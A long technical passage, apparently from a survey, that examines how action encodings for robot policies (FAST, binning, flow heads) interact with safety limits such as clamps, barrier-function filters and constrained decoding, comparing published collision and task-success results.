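Each ActionCodec2 token fills known positions in the action chunk, and a mask allows only tokens that fill the next empty position without overlapping a filled one. Dong and colleagues observed no malformed outputs in 12,510 episodes.

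For FAST, however, a mask that only counts integers could hide errors by turning some visible failures into motions that the software accepts as valid. In the two-axis example, it would allow the misplaced zero after the 3, because the sequence is still well short of its full length. At the end, it would forbid the token for 13 zeros and allow one for 12. The sequence would then have the right length and decode to the same 23 mm swing, but without an error message.

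### Decoders that accept every sequence

Binning and most learned codebooks avoid this problem because every sequence of action tokens of the right length decodes. A binned policy could still stop early or output an ordinary word, but the software can fix the number of tokens and allow only action tokens. Flow heads have no token sequence to decode and always return an array of the right shape.

ReAT also belongs to this group. It builds up an action chunk token by token, with each token encoding the error left after decoding the previous ones. The policy generates a fixed number of tokens, with the stop marker masked out, and the software keeps the decoded commands within the range of the training data. Zhan and colleagues caution that bounded outputs do not guarantee safe motion. With eight tokens, ReAT stacked the buckets in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for OAT.

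A decoder that accepts every policy output moves the robot even when the policy has learned very little. In the bucket task, the binned policy repeatedly approached the rim without lining up its grasp, and the diffusion policy closed its gripper too early and descended into the bucket. Both failed as often as FAST, but neither produced an error that software could detect.

FAST's decoding errors can therefore be useful if someone monitors them. Testing on held-out demonstrations would have revealed the high failure rates of both the bucket policy and the LoRA checkpoint before either controlled a robot. During operation, several failures in a row could trigger a stop that only a person can release, which would keep the arm from restarting unexpectedly. Monitoring these errors would miss every harmful chunk that decodes normally, so it can't replace limits on the robot's motion.

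## What limits applied after decoding catch and miss

Which failures a check misses depends largely on whether it compares the decoded command with fixed numbers, as simple limits do, or with a model of the robot's surroundings, as safety filters do.

### Clamps, rate limiters and stops

A clamp replaces any value beyond a bound with that bound. Developers can clamp each displacement, which caps the speed, or the target position, which keeps the hand inside a box. A clamp's output doesn't depend on earlier commands, so the plug robot can still alternate between +30 and −20 mm.

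A rate limiter also uses the previous command. The version in Franka's control library, listed in the ROS (Robot Operating System) documentation, takes the new velocity, the last velocity and acceleration, and the maximum velocity, acceleration and jerk. At Franka's jerk limit, it could spread the earlier 5 mm/s jump that stopped the arm over two milliseconds instead of one. The arm would then keep moving, with a lag of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Franka offers these functions to cope with imperfect network connections, not to make a policy safe.

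A protective stop is stricter because it aborts the motion. Franka Robotics arms stop this way when a trajectory violates a necessary condition. If it violates only a recommended condition, the arm keeps moving but doesn't follow the trajectory exactly. One error occurs when a joint trajectory starts far from the arm's actual position. This check could catch a badly placed chunk of absolute commands, but only if the software sends each chunk as a separate motion.

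Franka Robotics also gives a joint speed limit that shrinks near the end of the joint's range. Apart from the joint's fixed maximum speed, the limit is

√(2*bd*) − *c*,

where *d* is the remaining angle, *b* a deceleration and *c* a small safety offset. The square root is the highest speed from which the joint can brake to rest within *d*. If *b* were 5 rad/s², it would be 1 rad/s with 0.1 rad left and 0.1 rad/s with 0.001 rad left. Control barrier functions (CBFs) apply the same idea to objects around the robot.

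### Contact with people

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the 2016 rules for workspaces shared by people and robots (ISO/TS 15066). It also sets reliability requirements for the controls that carry out safety functions, so a filter running on an ordinary workstation doesn't meet them just by doing well on a benchmark.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) turned two modes from the 2016 document into constraints for learned policies. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be fully stopped whenever contact could occur. Under power and force limiting, it may touch a person if the impact stays below pain and injury thresholds, which the researchers express as kinetic energy.

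Suppose the moving part of the plug robot has an effective mass of 2 kg. The thresholds that Römer and colleagues used would then allow these speeds:

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that can move away | 0.265 J | 515 mm/s |
| Hand trapped against something | 0.014 J | 118 mm/s |
| Fork near an eye | 0.001 J | 32 mm/s |

The plug robot's binned commands can't exceed 300 mm/s. That is slow enough for a hand that can move away, but two and a half times the safe speed for a trapped hand. A narrow metal plug may also need lower thresholds than the gripper in the study.

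### Solving the filter for one axis

A CBF filter starts with a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a wall at position *W* and a plug at position *p*, the gap *h* = *W* − *p* will do. The filter then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The smaller the gap, the more slowly it may shrink. If the condition always holds, *h* is at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which approaches zero without reaching it.

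Among the velocities *u* that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal *u*₀ by minimizing (*u* − *u*₀)². This is a quadratic program, meaning a squared cost with linear constraints. For the wall, d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, so the constraint becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. If the proposal satisfies it, the cost is lowest at *u*₀ itself. Otherwise the cost rises as *u* moves away from *u*₀, so the best permitted value is the boundary:

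*u** = min(*u*₀, α*h*).

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets α to 10 per second. With that value, a plug moving at 120 mm/s would start to slow down 12 mm from the wall.

Real filters act in steps. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use a discrete version of the condition, in which the next *h* must be at least (1 − γ) times the current one. For a displacement *a* towards the wall, this means *a* ≤ γ*h*. Suppose a drinking glass stands 40 mm in front of the plug, γ is 0.5, and the policy proposes its usual chunk:

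| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed (mm) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest allowed (mm) | 20 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Executed (mm) | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Gap afterwards (mm) | 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The value of γ is roughly α times the duration of a control step. An α of 10 per second gives a γ of 0.5 at 20 Hz, the control rate in Hu and colleagues' simulations. At 10 Hz, γ is 1 and the plug can reach the glass in one step, while at 5 Hz, γ is 2 and the plug can go through it. Developers who copy α from a paper therefore also need to check the control rate.

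If the obstacle approaches by *v* per step, the limit becomes *a* ≤ γ*h* − *v*. The hand in the earlier example is 40 mm away and approaches by 30 mm per step, so the limit is −10 mm and the plug must retreat by at least 10 mm. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would allow an advance of up to 20 mm. If the plug then advances its usual 12 mm, it meets the hand within that step.

### Rounding after the filter

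A filtered displacement normally goes straight to the controller. If a designer encodes it again, for example because an interface accepts only tokens, rounding can undo part of the correction.

Let *q* be the largest rounding error. In the worst case, every error points towards the obstacle, so that

*h*ₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)*h*ₜ − *q*.

Over many steps the errors contribute at most *q*(1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + …) = *q*/γ. The filter therefore needs an extra margin of *q*/γ between the robot and the obstacle. For the plug robot, this comes to:

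| Encoding | Largest rounding error | Margin with γ = 0.5 | Margin with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 bins | 0.098 mm | 0.2 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 16 bins | 1.56 mm | 3.1 mm | 15.6 mm |

A lower γ makes the robot slow down earlier, but it needs a larger margin because each step corrects less of the accumulated error. With 16 bins and no margin, the plug would creep forward by 0.31 mm per step even after reaching the surface. With γ = 0.5, the filter would not command a retreat large enough to survive rounding until the plug was 2.5 mm too far.

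In three dimensions, all three coordinates can be off in the direction of the obstacle, which raises the margin by a factor of up to √3. On a single axis, the designer can avoid needing the margin by always rounding away from the obstacle.

With fine bins, other errors matter far more. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a median error of 20.8 mm in the estimated centre of a stationary obstacle, about a hundred times the 0.2 mm margin.

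### Filters on VLA policies

Hu and colleagues call their filter AEGIS. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the image. A CBF then keeps the ellipsoid around the robot's hand apart from the one around the obstacle, as in the filter from the first section. This takes 0.356 ms per control step.

The researchers also built SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, and tested AEGIS there on π0.5 in 1,600 episodes. With the full range of actions, task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because without the filter, the robot often knocked over obstacles that then blocked its target.

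Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. Yet 31% of the filtered episodes contained a collision, which Hu and colleagues attribute to misidentified or badly located obstacles, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard. That figure is an average, and results varied widely between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on which of eight object-handling scenes was tested.

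Agarwal and Raghunathan extend AEGIS to the wrist and forearm. Their filter guards five ellipsoids and tracks a moving obstacle in the camera image every fifth control step. For stationary obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand cut collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. A small real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Park and colleagues found a way to decide what counts as an obstacle with less computation. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. One head in π0.5 mostly attends to the object that the policy is about to approach. At each step, their filter, KNOWS, treats every tracked object except that one as an obstacle. It takes 49 ms per step, just under the 50 ms available at a control rate of 20 Hz. When obstacles moved, KNOWS collided in 27% of episodes,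 compared with 71% for a filter that received exact obstacle positions at the start but never updated them.

| Filter on π0.5 | Obstacles | Episodes with a collision | Finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | stationary | 83% → 31% | not reported |
| KNOWS | stationary | 82% → 27% | 16% → 57% |
| KNOWS | moving | 76% → 27% | 21% → 56% |
| Multi-link filter | stationary | 83% → 27% | 15% → 52% |
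| Multi-link filter | mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 29% → 50% |

These simulated collisions include slight ones, because Agarwal and Raghunathan count any episode in which the obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm. If only recorded contact between robot and obstacle counts, their last result is a drop from 54% to 13%. Even so, none of these filters comes close to eliminating collisions in simulation.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

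Suppose the filter accounts for the hand's speed, but the plug can retreat by at most 19.9 mm per step. In the first step, it retreats 10 mm and the gap shrinks to 20 mm. In the second step, it would have to retreat 20 mm, so the quadratic program has no solution.

In such cases, the multi-link filter executes the policy's original action, so the plug would advance 12 mm towards the hand. KNOWS commands zero displacement, so the plug would stand still and the hand would reach it in that step. This zero is in physical units, whereas FAST's fallback uses normalized units. Retreating at full speed would delay contact until the third step.

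Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, instead allow violations at a price. Their filter also corrects a whole chunk at once, because filtering each action separately can overreact to small disturbances and make the robot jitter. For proposed actions *aₖ*⁰, it minimizes

Σ‖*aₖ* − *aₖ*⁰‖² + λΣ‖*aₖ* − *aₖ*₋₁‖² + ρΣξₖ,

subject to

*h*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)*h*ₖ − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0.

The first term penalizes moving the chunk away from the policy's output, the second penalizes abrupt changes between actions, and the third penalizes each violation ξ.

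The safety of this design depends on ρ. If the second step of the hand example is solved alone, in millimetres and without the smoothness term, the optimal action with ρ = 10 is still a 7 mm advance towards the hand. The plug retreats at full speed only if ρ is at least 64. This kind of filter therefore doesn't enforce a hard limit, even though it always returns an answer.

Cui and colleagues report one demonstration on a real robot, which was running π0 and had to move a bowl past a fragile bottle. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. They don't report collision rates for the filter, so it isn't clear how much filtering whole chunks helps.

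The filter also runs only when a new chunk arrives. If the plug robot executes its whole chunk, it could take almost a second to react to a hand entering its path. The robot would still need a fast limit on individual commands at a lower level of control.

### Which limit catches which failure

This table shows which failures from the previous sections the limits catch and which they miss. "If modelled" means the filter has an accurate, current model of the obstacle and doesn't exempt it as the target.

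| Failure | Clamp | Rate limiter or protective stop | Force or energy limit | Obstacle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated retreat | no, can cause it | no | limits the impact | if modelled and nothing clips the result |
| Jerk from bin flicker | no | yes, above the jerk limit | no | no |
| Slow drift | no | no | limits the impact | if modelled |
| Wrong token | only if out of range | only if the jump is abrupt | limits the impact | if modelled |
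| Zero chunk, delta commands | no | no | limits the impact | if modelled |
| Zero chunk, absolute commands | no | if the jump is large | limits the impact | if modelled |
| Switch between two paths | no | only if the jump is large | limits the impact | if modelled |

**Saturation.** A speed limit doesn't catch a plug that retreats too slowly. Under speed and separation monitoring, the plug only has to stop before the hand can reach it, and a code with a token for standing still can express that. Being unable to retreat quickly is therefore less serious than it first appears, unless the robot is already pressing on someone.

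Römer and colleagues' software plans a smooth trajectory through all of a policy's targets, with limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk, instead of sending the targets straight to the arm. Under these limits, an arm whose binned joint angle flickers between two values would still visit both positions, but it would move slowly instead of shaking. An obstacle filter wouldn't react to the flickering in free space.

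Slow drift passes every check on speed, acceleration and jerk. Only an obstacle filter can stop it before contact, and the filter may miss a few millimetres of drift because that is small compared with the typical errors in its model. The filter also has to ignore the object the robot is supposed to touch, so when FAST's rounding pushes the plug 3.7 mm too far into the socket, only a limit on force can help.

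When the policy predicted the wrong token, −6 instead of 6, the plug accelerated smoothly and reached the socket at 139 mm/s, an ordinary speed for this robot. But with an effective mass of 2 kg, its kinetic energy is 0.019 J, which exceeds the limit for a trapped hand. A system that tracks the hand and enforces this limit would slow the plug before contact.

If the decoder falls back to a zero chunk, a robot using delta commands advances steadily and passes every speed check. With absolute commands, the robot jumps, which would probably trigger the protective stop. In both cases, an error signal from the decoder is a better safeguard.

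**A switch between two paths.** In the earlier example, the switch stayed just within Franka's acceleration limit even with absolute commands, so a check on that limit would miss it. A filter that models the post can keep the plug from hitting it but may leave the plug stuck in front of it.

A geometric filter also cannot detect that the robot has picked up the wrong object or is spilling the contents of a bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests a learned barrier on a policy that, without a filter, lifted a bag and spilled it every time. Filters can therefore address hazards other than collisions, but only if someone has anticipated them.

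### What interventions cost

Like the filter from the first section, AEGIS can push a policy into unfamiliar states. Hu and colleagues saw π0.5 behave erratically after AEGIS had lifted the hand unusually high to avoid an obstacle. On long tasks with the full range of actions, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The learned barrier for the bag also sometimes pushed its policy into unfamiliar states and lowered task success.

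In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 21.9% of episodes, up from 1.5%. They point out that the policy doesn't observe the filter's corrections until it predicts the next chunk. With delta commands, a 20 mm sideways correction would also persist for the rest of the chunk, so the plug would miss the socket by 20 mm.

Römer and colleagues' software brakes the robot along the path the policy planned, which avoids sideways corrections. Before each small movement, the software computes everywhere the person could be, given limits on human speed and acceleration. It allows the movement only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards. Otherwise the robot follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

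When a real robot sorted blocks next to a person, it succeeded in 80% of 30 trials with path-following brakes and 43% with a CBF filter. In three simulated tasks, average success was 69% with the brakes and 4% with the CBF filter. Across all the real tasks, average success was 80% with the braking filter and 79% without any filter. The unfiltered policies violated the safety constraints in every trial of those tasks, and the braking filter prevented the violations.

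The policy must not receive the robot's speed as an input, because an unexpectedly slow arm would then give it unfamiliar input. Braking also can't steer the robot around a stationary obstacle, so if a box blocks the path, the robot waits until someone moves the box.

Huang and colleagues therefore keep the CBF filter and change the training data. Their method, InteR-VLA, adds 150 demonstrations per task to 50 ordinary ones. In one version, the added demonstrations follow curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present. In another, they go over an obstacle or around either side of it. A comparison policy gets 150 more ordinary demonstrations instead. The table breaks down the success rates with the filter, which the first section gave as ranges.

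| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Variety in the demonstrations seems to matter more than quantity. For π0.5 on the sponge task, adding 50 varied demonstrations gave a rate of 50% to 60%, far more than 150 ordinary ones did. The benefit also carried over between tasks. After training on obstacle avoidance with the sponge and only ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials.

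Huang and colleagues give a short proof of why this should help. Let *p*₀ describe the states in ordinary demonstrations, *p*ᵥ those in the varied ones, and *p*ₛ those the robot visits with the filter on. If a share β of the data is varied, the distance *d* between the mixture and *p*ₛ satisfies

*d* ≤ (1 − β) *d*(*p*₀, *p*ₛ) + β *d*(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₛ).

If the varied demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to the filtered states, adding them brings the dataset closer too. In the proof, *p*ₛ is fixed, but a retrained policy will visit different states. Closer data also doesn't guarantee success, so the robot trials are stronger evidence than the proof.

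The varied data can't replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 65% to 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

### No tests on token policies

All of these filter results come from policies with continuous action heads. AEGIS, KNOWS and the multi-link filter ran on π0.5, and the chunk-level filter ran on π0. Römer and colleagues used a diffusion policy and SmolVLA, a flow-matching VLA, while Huang and colleagues used π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Hu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT, which also produces real-valued actions, but only without a filter.

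Collision avoidance should carry over to tokenized policies because the filters work on decoded commands, but task success after an intervention may not. A filter can move the robot into less familiar states, and one version of SHAPE generated almost no decodable sequences on unfamiliar recordings, so a FAST policy might avoid the obstacle and then fail to produce a valid chunk. Researchers could test this by comparing the decoding failure rate just before and after each intervention.

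## Safety constraints applied while the action is generated

The limits in the last section apply after the model has finished the chunk, too late for the model to adapt the remaining steps. A constraint can also apply earlier, while the model is still choosing tokens or denoising the action. The software then has to check an unfinished action, which is much easier with some encodings than with others.

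### Masking forbidden bins

Every bin token stands for a known displacement, so the software can check it before the policy picks it. Suppose the plug robot has only five bins, each 10 mm wide, and a glass stands 12 mm in front of the plug. The software sets the probabilities of the two tokens that would hit the glass to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.35:

| Displacement | −15 mm | −5 mm | 5 mm | 15 mm | 25 mm |
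|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 2% | 8% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| After masking | 6% | 23% | 71% | 0 | 0 |

A filter applied after decoding could shorten a 15 mm step to just under 12 mm, whereas the mask allows at most 5 mm. With 255 bins, this difference nearly disappears. The advantage of the mask is that the policy generates the rest of the chunk from the step the robot will actually take.

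A mask can also forbid every token. Suppose a hand is 20 mm away and approaches by 30 mm per step. The CBF condition from the last section (with γ = 0.5) requires a retreat of at least 20 mm, but the largest retreat in this vocabulary is 15 mm. The mask sets all five probabilities to zero, so they can't be renormalized and the developer needs a fallback. One sensible fallback is the token that violates the condition least, because a 15 mm retreat still leaves a gap of 5 mm after the step, whereas with a 5 mm retreat the hand reaches the plug. Switching off the mask would be worse, since the policy puts 90% of its probability on moving forward.

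A binned policy picks the coordinates of a movement one at a time, but whether the movement hits an obstacle depends on all of them together. Suppose the plug may advance 15 mm only if it also moves at least 10 mm sideways, and the policy picks the forward token first. A strict mask forbids the advance, which blocks a safe way around the obstacle. A lenient mask allows the advance and then forbids every sideways token below 10 mm. The lenient mask is safe as long as the software confirms at each token that at least one safe completion remains.

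### Rules that extend over time

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) masks actions that would break rules written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change over time. An STL rule can require a robot to avoid one region until it has visited another, or never to re-enter a region it has left. Each rule has a robustness value, which is positive if the robot obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. For a rule that always applies, its robustness is the smallest margin at any moment.

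At each step, the software uses a simple model of a wheeled vehicle to predict where every available move would take the robot. Hard constrained decoding then masks the moves that would break the rule. Robustness constrained decoding keeps every move possible but raises its logit *zᵢ*, the score from which the policy computes its probability:

*z*′ᵢ = *zᵢ* + β exp(α*rᵢ*),

where *rᵢ* is the robustness after move *i*.

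The soft version depends heavily on its settings. In the five-bin example, let *r* be the remaining distance to the glass in centimetres and α be 1. Setting β = 0.1 lowers the plug's chance of hitting the glass only from 65% to 56%. With β = 1, the plug almost always retreats by 15 mm, because the bonus grows exponentially with distance. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) instead gives a formula for the smallest change to the action probabilities that achieves a chosen level of STL satisfaction.

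Kapoor and colleagues tested their methods on SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, three policies that steer robots through simulated homes. These policies choose from a short list of moves, such as driving forward or turning, and do not output binned arm commands. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each forbidden move with a default one, such as turning in place. These are averages over the three policies and four rules, with 200 episodes per combination:

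| Method | Episodes that obeyed the rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76% | 81% |
| Default move | 100% | 71% |
| Hard mask | 100% | 73% |
| Soft weighting | 90% | 78% |

The hard mask beat the default move in all twelve combinations, by 0.5 to 5 points. The advantage is small, but it supports letting the policy choose among the safe options. Perfect compliance depends on the robot moving as the model predicts. With errors of 1 cm and 1° added at each step, compliance fell slightly.

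All four rules concern the robot's position, which turning in place doesn't change, so a robot that obeys a rule always has an allowed move. Kapoor and colleagues specify no fallback for when no move is allowed. An arm near a moving hand has no move that is always allowed, so the 100% figure probably won't carry over to binned arm policies, which the study didn't test.

In a second comparison, the mask was added to a policy already trained with reinforcement learning to avoid fragile and dangerous objects. Its safety cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015, and its task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. With Flare, the mask lowered the safety cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. Masking thus seems to add to safety training rather than make it unnecessary.

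### Safe steps that lead to a dead end

A mask that checks one step at a time can let a robot into a place from which it can't finish safely. Suppose a policy goes left with a probability of 80% and right with 20%, and neither first step breaks a rule. On the left, only 5% of the policy's continuations are safe, while on the right all of them are. A stepwise mask still sends the robot left 80% of the time and then has to forbid nearly everything. If the software could condition on the whole sequence being safe, it would go left with a probability of

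0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 17%.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive this correction for a general policy. The ideal probability of an action is proportional to

π(*a*) · exp(β*R* − λ*C*) · *Z*(*a*),

where π is the policy's probability, *R* and *C* are the immediate reward and cost, and *Z* measures how much safe completion remains possible afterwards. If β and λ are zero, *Z* is the probability that the same policy will finish the task safely after action *a*. A dead end has a *Z* of zero, even if another controller could escape from it.

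Computing *Z* exactly would require simulating the future, so the method, VICS-G, estimates it for a few candidate actions, and only when an alarm flags the policy's own choice as potentially risky. On six versions of a simulated household benchmark, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. In one search for an apple, the unconstrained policy failed with a safety cost of 23. Soft weighting ended the episode early with a safety cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Stopping early may well be the better outcome near a person, although it counts as a failure on a benchmark.

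VICS-G never examines a dead end that the alarm misses. If no candidate passes the checks, the robot executes the policy's original action, so VICS-G doesn't enforce a hard limit either.

### Why FAST resists masks

A FAST token sets frequency coefficients, not the displacement at a particular moment. The inverse transform computes each step from all the integers, so no step is final until the policy has chosen the last one. This is how the first and last steps of the plug robot's example chunk change as the integers arrive, with zeros in place of the missing ones:

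| Integers so far | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 3, 6 | 14.0 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 3, 6, −1 | 12.9 mm | −0.3 mm |
| 3, 6, −1, −1 | 11.9 mm | 0.7 mm |

Suppose no step may exceed 13 mm. The finished chunk obeys this limit, but a mask that treats the integers not yet generated as zeros would reject the 6, because the first step is 14.0 mm at that point. A mask that allows for every possible continuation would not help either. If each remaining integer can lie between −32 and 32, then after the 3 the first step could still be anything from −202 to 217 mm.

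Because the transform preserves the sum of squares, a conservative mask could require the squares of the plug's integers to add up to at most 100. Every step would then stay within the normal range, whatever the order of the tokens. The example chunk has a sum of 47 and passes. But a steady motion is encoded entirely in the first integer, so this mask would also limit a steady retreat to 2.9 mm per step, which is dangerous if the robot has to back away from an approaching hand.

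FAST does suit one kind of limit, a cap on the plug's total travel, because only the first integer, *q*₀, affects that total. The plug travels 50 + 7.9*q*₀ mm, so the software can keep it from ending more than 70 mm ahead by forbidding any *q*₀ above 2. This mask enforces the limit exactly, but it doesn't constrain the path, so the plug could still pass 70 mm on the way and come back.

To enforce a limit on individual steps, the software can instead finish the chunk, decode it and generate another if any step breaks the limit. Each attempt takes 750 ms, so the plug robot would soon run out of commands to execute.

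### Steering with inserted tokens

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) shows that a user can steer a FAST policy by setting a few of its action tokens. The user presses a key for one of six directions. The software converts this into a constant velocity for each joint, encodes the motion with FAST and puts some of the resulting tokens into the policy's output. The policy then generates the remaining tokens.

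They tested this on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, with a bowl surrounded by four blocks and an instruction that didn't say which block to pick up. Complete sequences had 8 to 36 tokens. The table shows how often the arm moved the intended block, and how direct its path to the block was, with 1 for a straight line:

| Tokens inserted at the start | Intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
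| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Inserting one token was not enough to set the direction, plausibly because the robot's chunks have eight action dimensions and a single token may cover the average velocity of only one or two joints. With more inserted tokens, the arm tended to overshoot the block.

Inserting two tokens at a later point in the sequence affected the arm's choice of block much less, though the arm still put a block in the bowl. Chan and Kao conclude that the early, low-frequency tokens control the overall motion and later ones refine it. That fits the transform, but the difference is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. A constant velocity has no high-frequency content, so the later tokens of the inserted motion mostly encode zeros and carry little information about direction.

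The method can correct a wrong choice of object. For two instructions, the policy always picked up the wrong block, and steering raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. In a study with seven users, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% when the task was to put a banana in a drawer and close it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% when the task was to swap objects.

Letting the policy complete the chunk is a weakness for safety. Inserted tokens steered the arm towards a block, but they did not set how far it moved or its speed at any moment, and later tokens can counteract them. Chan and Kao didn't test whether inserted tokens can keep the arm away from something. An operator could use this method to guide a robot, but stopping it still requires a control that acts after decoding.

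### Correcting a flow head between sampling steps

A flow head revises the whole chunk at every sampling step, so the software can correct the unfinished chunk and let the network continue from there. In the example with the post, the left path is at −1 and the right path is at +1. If a person stands on the left, only values of at least 0.5 are safe.

A sample that starts at −0.5 normally ends at −1. A filter after generation would move it to the nearest safe value, 0.5, and the plug would scrape along the edge of the post. If the software raises the sample to at least 0.5 after each of the four steps, the sample moves through 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63 and ends at 1.00. The early corrections bring the sample close enough to the right-hand path for the network to move it the rest of the way.

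English and colleagues apply this idea to π0.5. After each of ten sampling steps, their software adds up the displacements in the unfinished chunk to predict where the hand will go. If a predicted position violates the CBF condition, the software computes the smallest change to the whole chunk that makes every predicted position satisfy it. This takes less than a millisecond.

Correcting the whole chunk spreads the change over many steps. Suppose a glass stands 40 mm in front of the plug and the only requirement is that the plug doesn't pass its surface. A filter that checks one step at a time would execute 12, 12, 12 and 4 mm and then stop. The smallest change to the whole chunk gives

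8.3, 8.3, 8.3, 7.3, 5.3, 2.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 mm,

so the plug slows down from the start and arrives gently.

In simulation, English and colleagues compared the method with the unmodified policy and with AEGIS, the filter that corrects each action after generation:

| Method | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 81% | 51% | 36% |
| AEGIS | 22% | 68% | 44% |
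| Correction during sampling | 17% | 82% | 77% |

The large gain on long tasks supports the argument that the network handles corrections better when it can respond to them. The gain in collision avoidance is smaller and less consistent. In one scene, the new method avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. The new method also received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

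*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports tests on a small real arm. The method combines the barriers for all the steps of a chunk into one smooth function and solves a quadratic program during sampling. The program can also cap joint speeds and penalize abrupt changes between actions. Across more than 150 trials in total, π0 stayed safe in 15% of those without a constraint, 68% of those with an alternative barrier method and 100% of those with the new method. Task success rates were 75%, 68% and 77%, respectively. If about 50 of the trials used the new method, a true violation rate of up to 6% would still be consistent with the 100% result.

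### Whether the finished chunk is safe

A constraint that held halfway through sampling may not hold at the end, because the network keeps changing the chunk. English and colleagues also correct the chunk after the last sampling step. If the solver finds a solution for this final correction, the finished chunk satisfies the constraint regardless of what happened earlier. The guarantee therefore comes from the final correction, which works like a filter after generation. The earlier corrections make the motion easier for the policy to continue.

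Even so, 17% of their episodes had a collision. The constraint treats every obstacle as a sphere and covers only the hand, so the forearm can still hit something.

The barrier-enhanced method's claimed guarantee is that the chunk stays in the safe set during sampling. Such a guarantee normally requires the chunk to start in the safe set, but sampling starts from random noise, which may be outside it. The barrier condition then pulls the chunk back at an exponential rate. If the noise puts the plug 40 mm beyond a wall and the condition is d*h*/dτ ≥ −3*h*, the finished chunk could still put it 2 mm beyond the wall. A higher rate makes this error negligible in theory, but a sampler that takes only a few large steps follows the theory less closely. It is therefore safer to check the finished chunk as well.

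Early corrections can also respond to collisions that exist only in the noise. For the plug robot, pure noise moves the plug 50 mm forward on average, with a standard deviation of 79 mm. If a glass stands 80 mm away, more than a third of the starting samples end beyond it, even though the demonstrated motion of 70 mm is safe. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) therefore starts with a loose constraint and tightens it as the noise disappears. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2026) generates a path without constraints and then corrects it with a barrier program. This method plans paths rather than controlling a VLA, but the same two stages would suit an action chunk.

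*ActSafeGuard* (2026) shortens each update to keep the action within the constraint. For example, if an update would take a normalized command from 0.28 to 1.4 and the limit is 1, the software applies only 64% of the update. The operation is differentiable, so developers can include it in training, and the network learns to produce actions with the constraint in place.

Constraints that split the safe actions into separate regions are harder to apply. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) presents a method that needs only a yes-or-no check of whether an action is allowed, but warns that the method's simple interpolation paths may become unreliable when the safe region has a complicated shape. For example, a straight line from the path left of the post to the path right of it goes through the post.

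### Token probability as a warning signal

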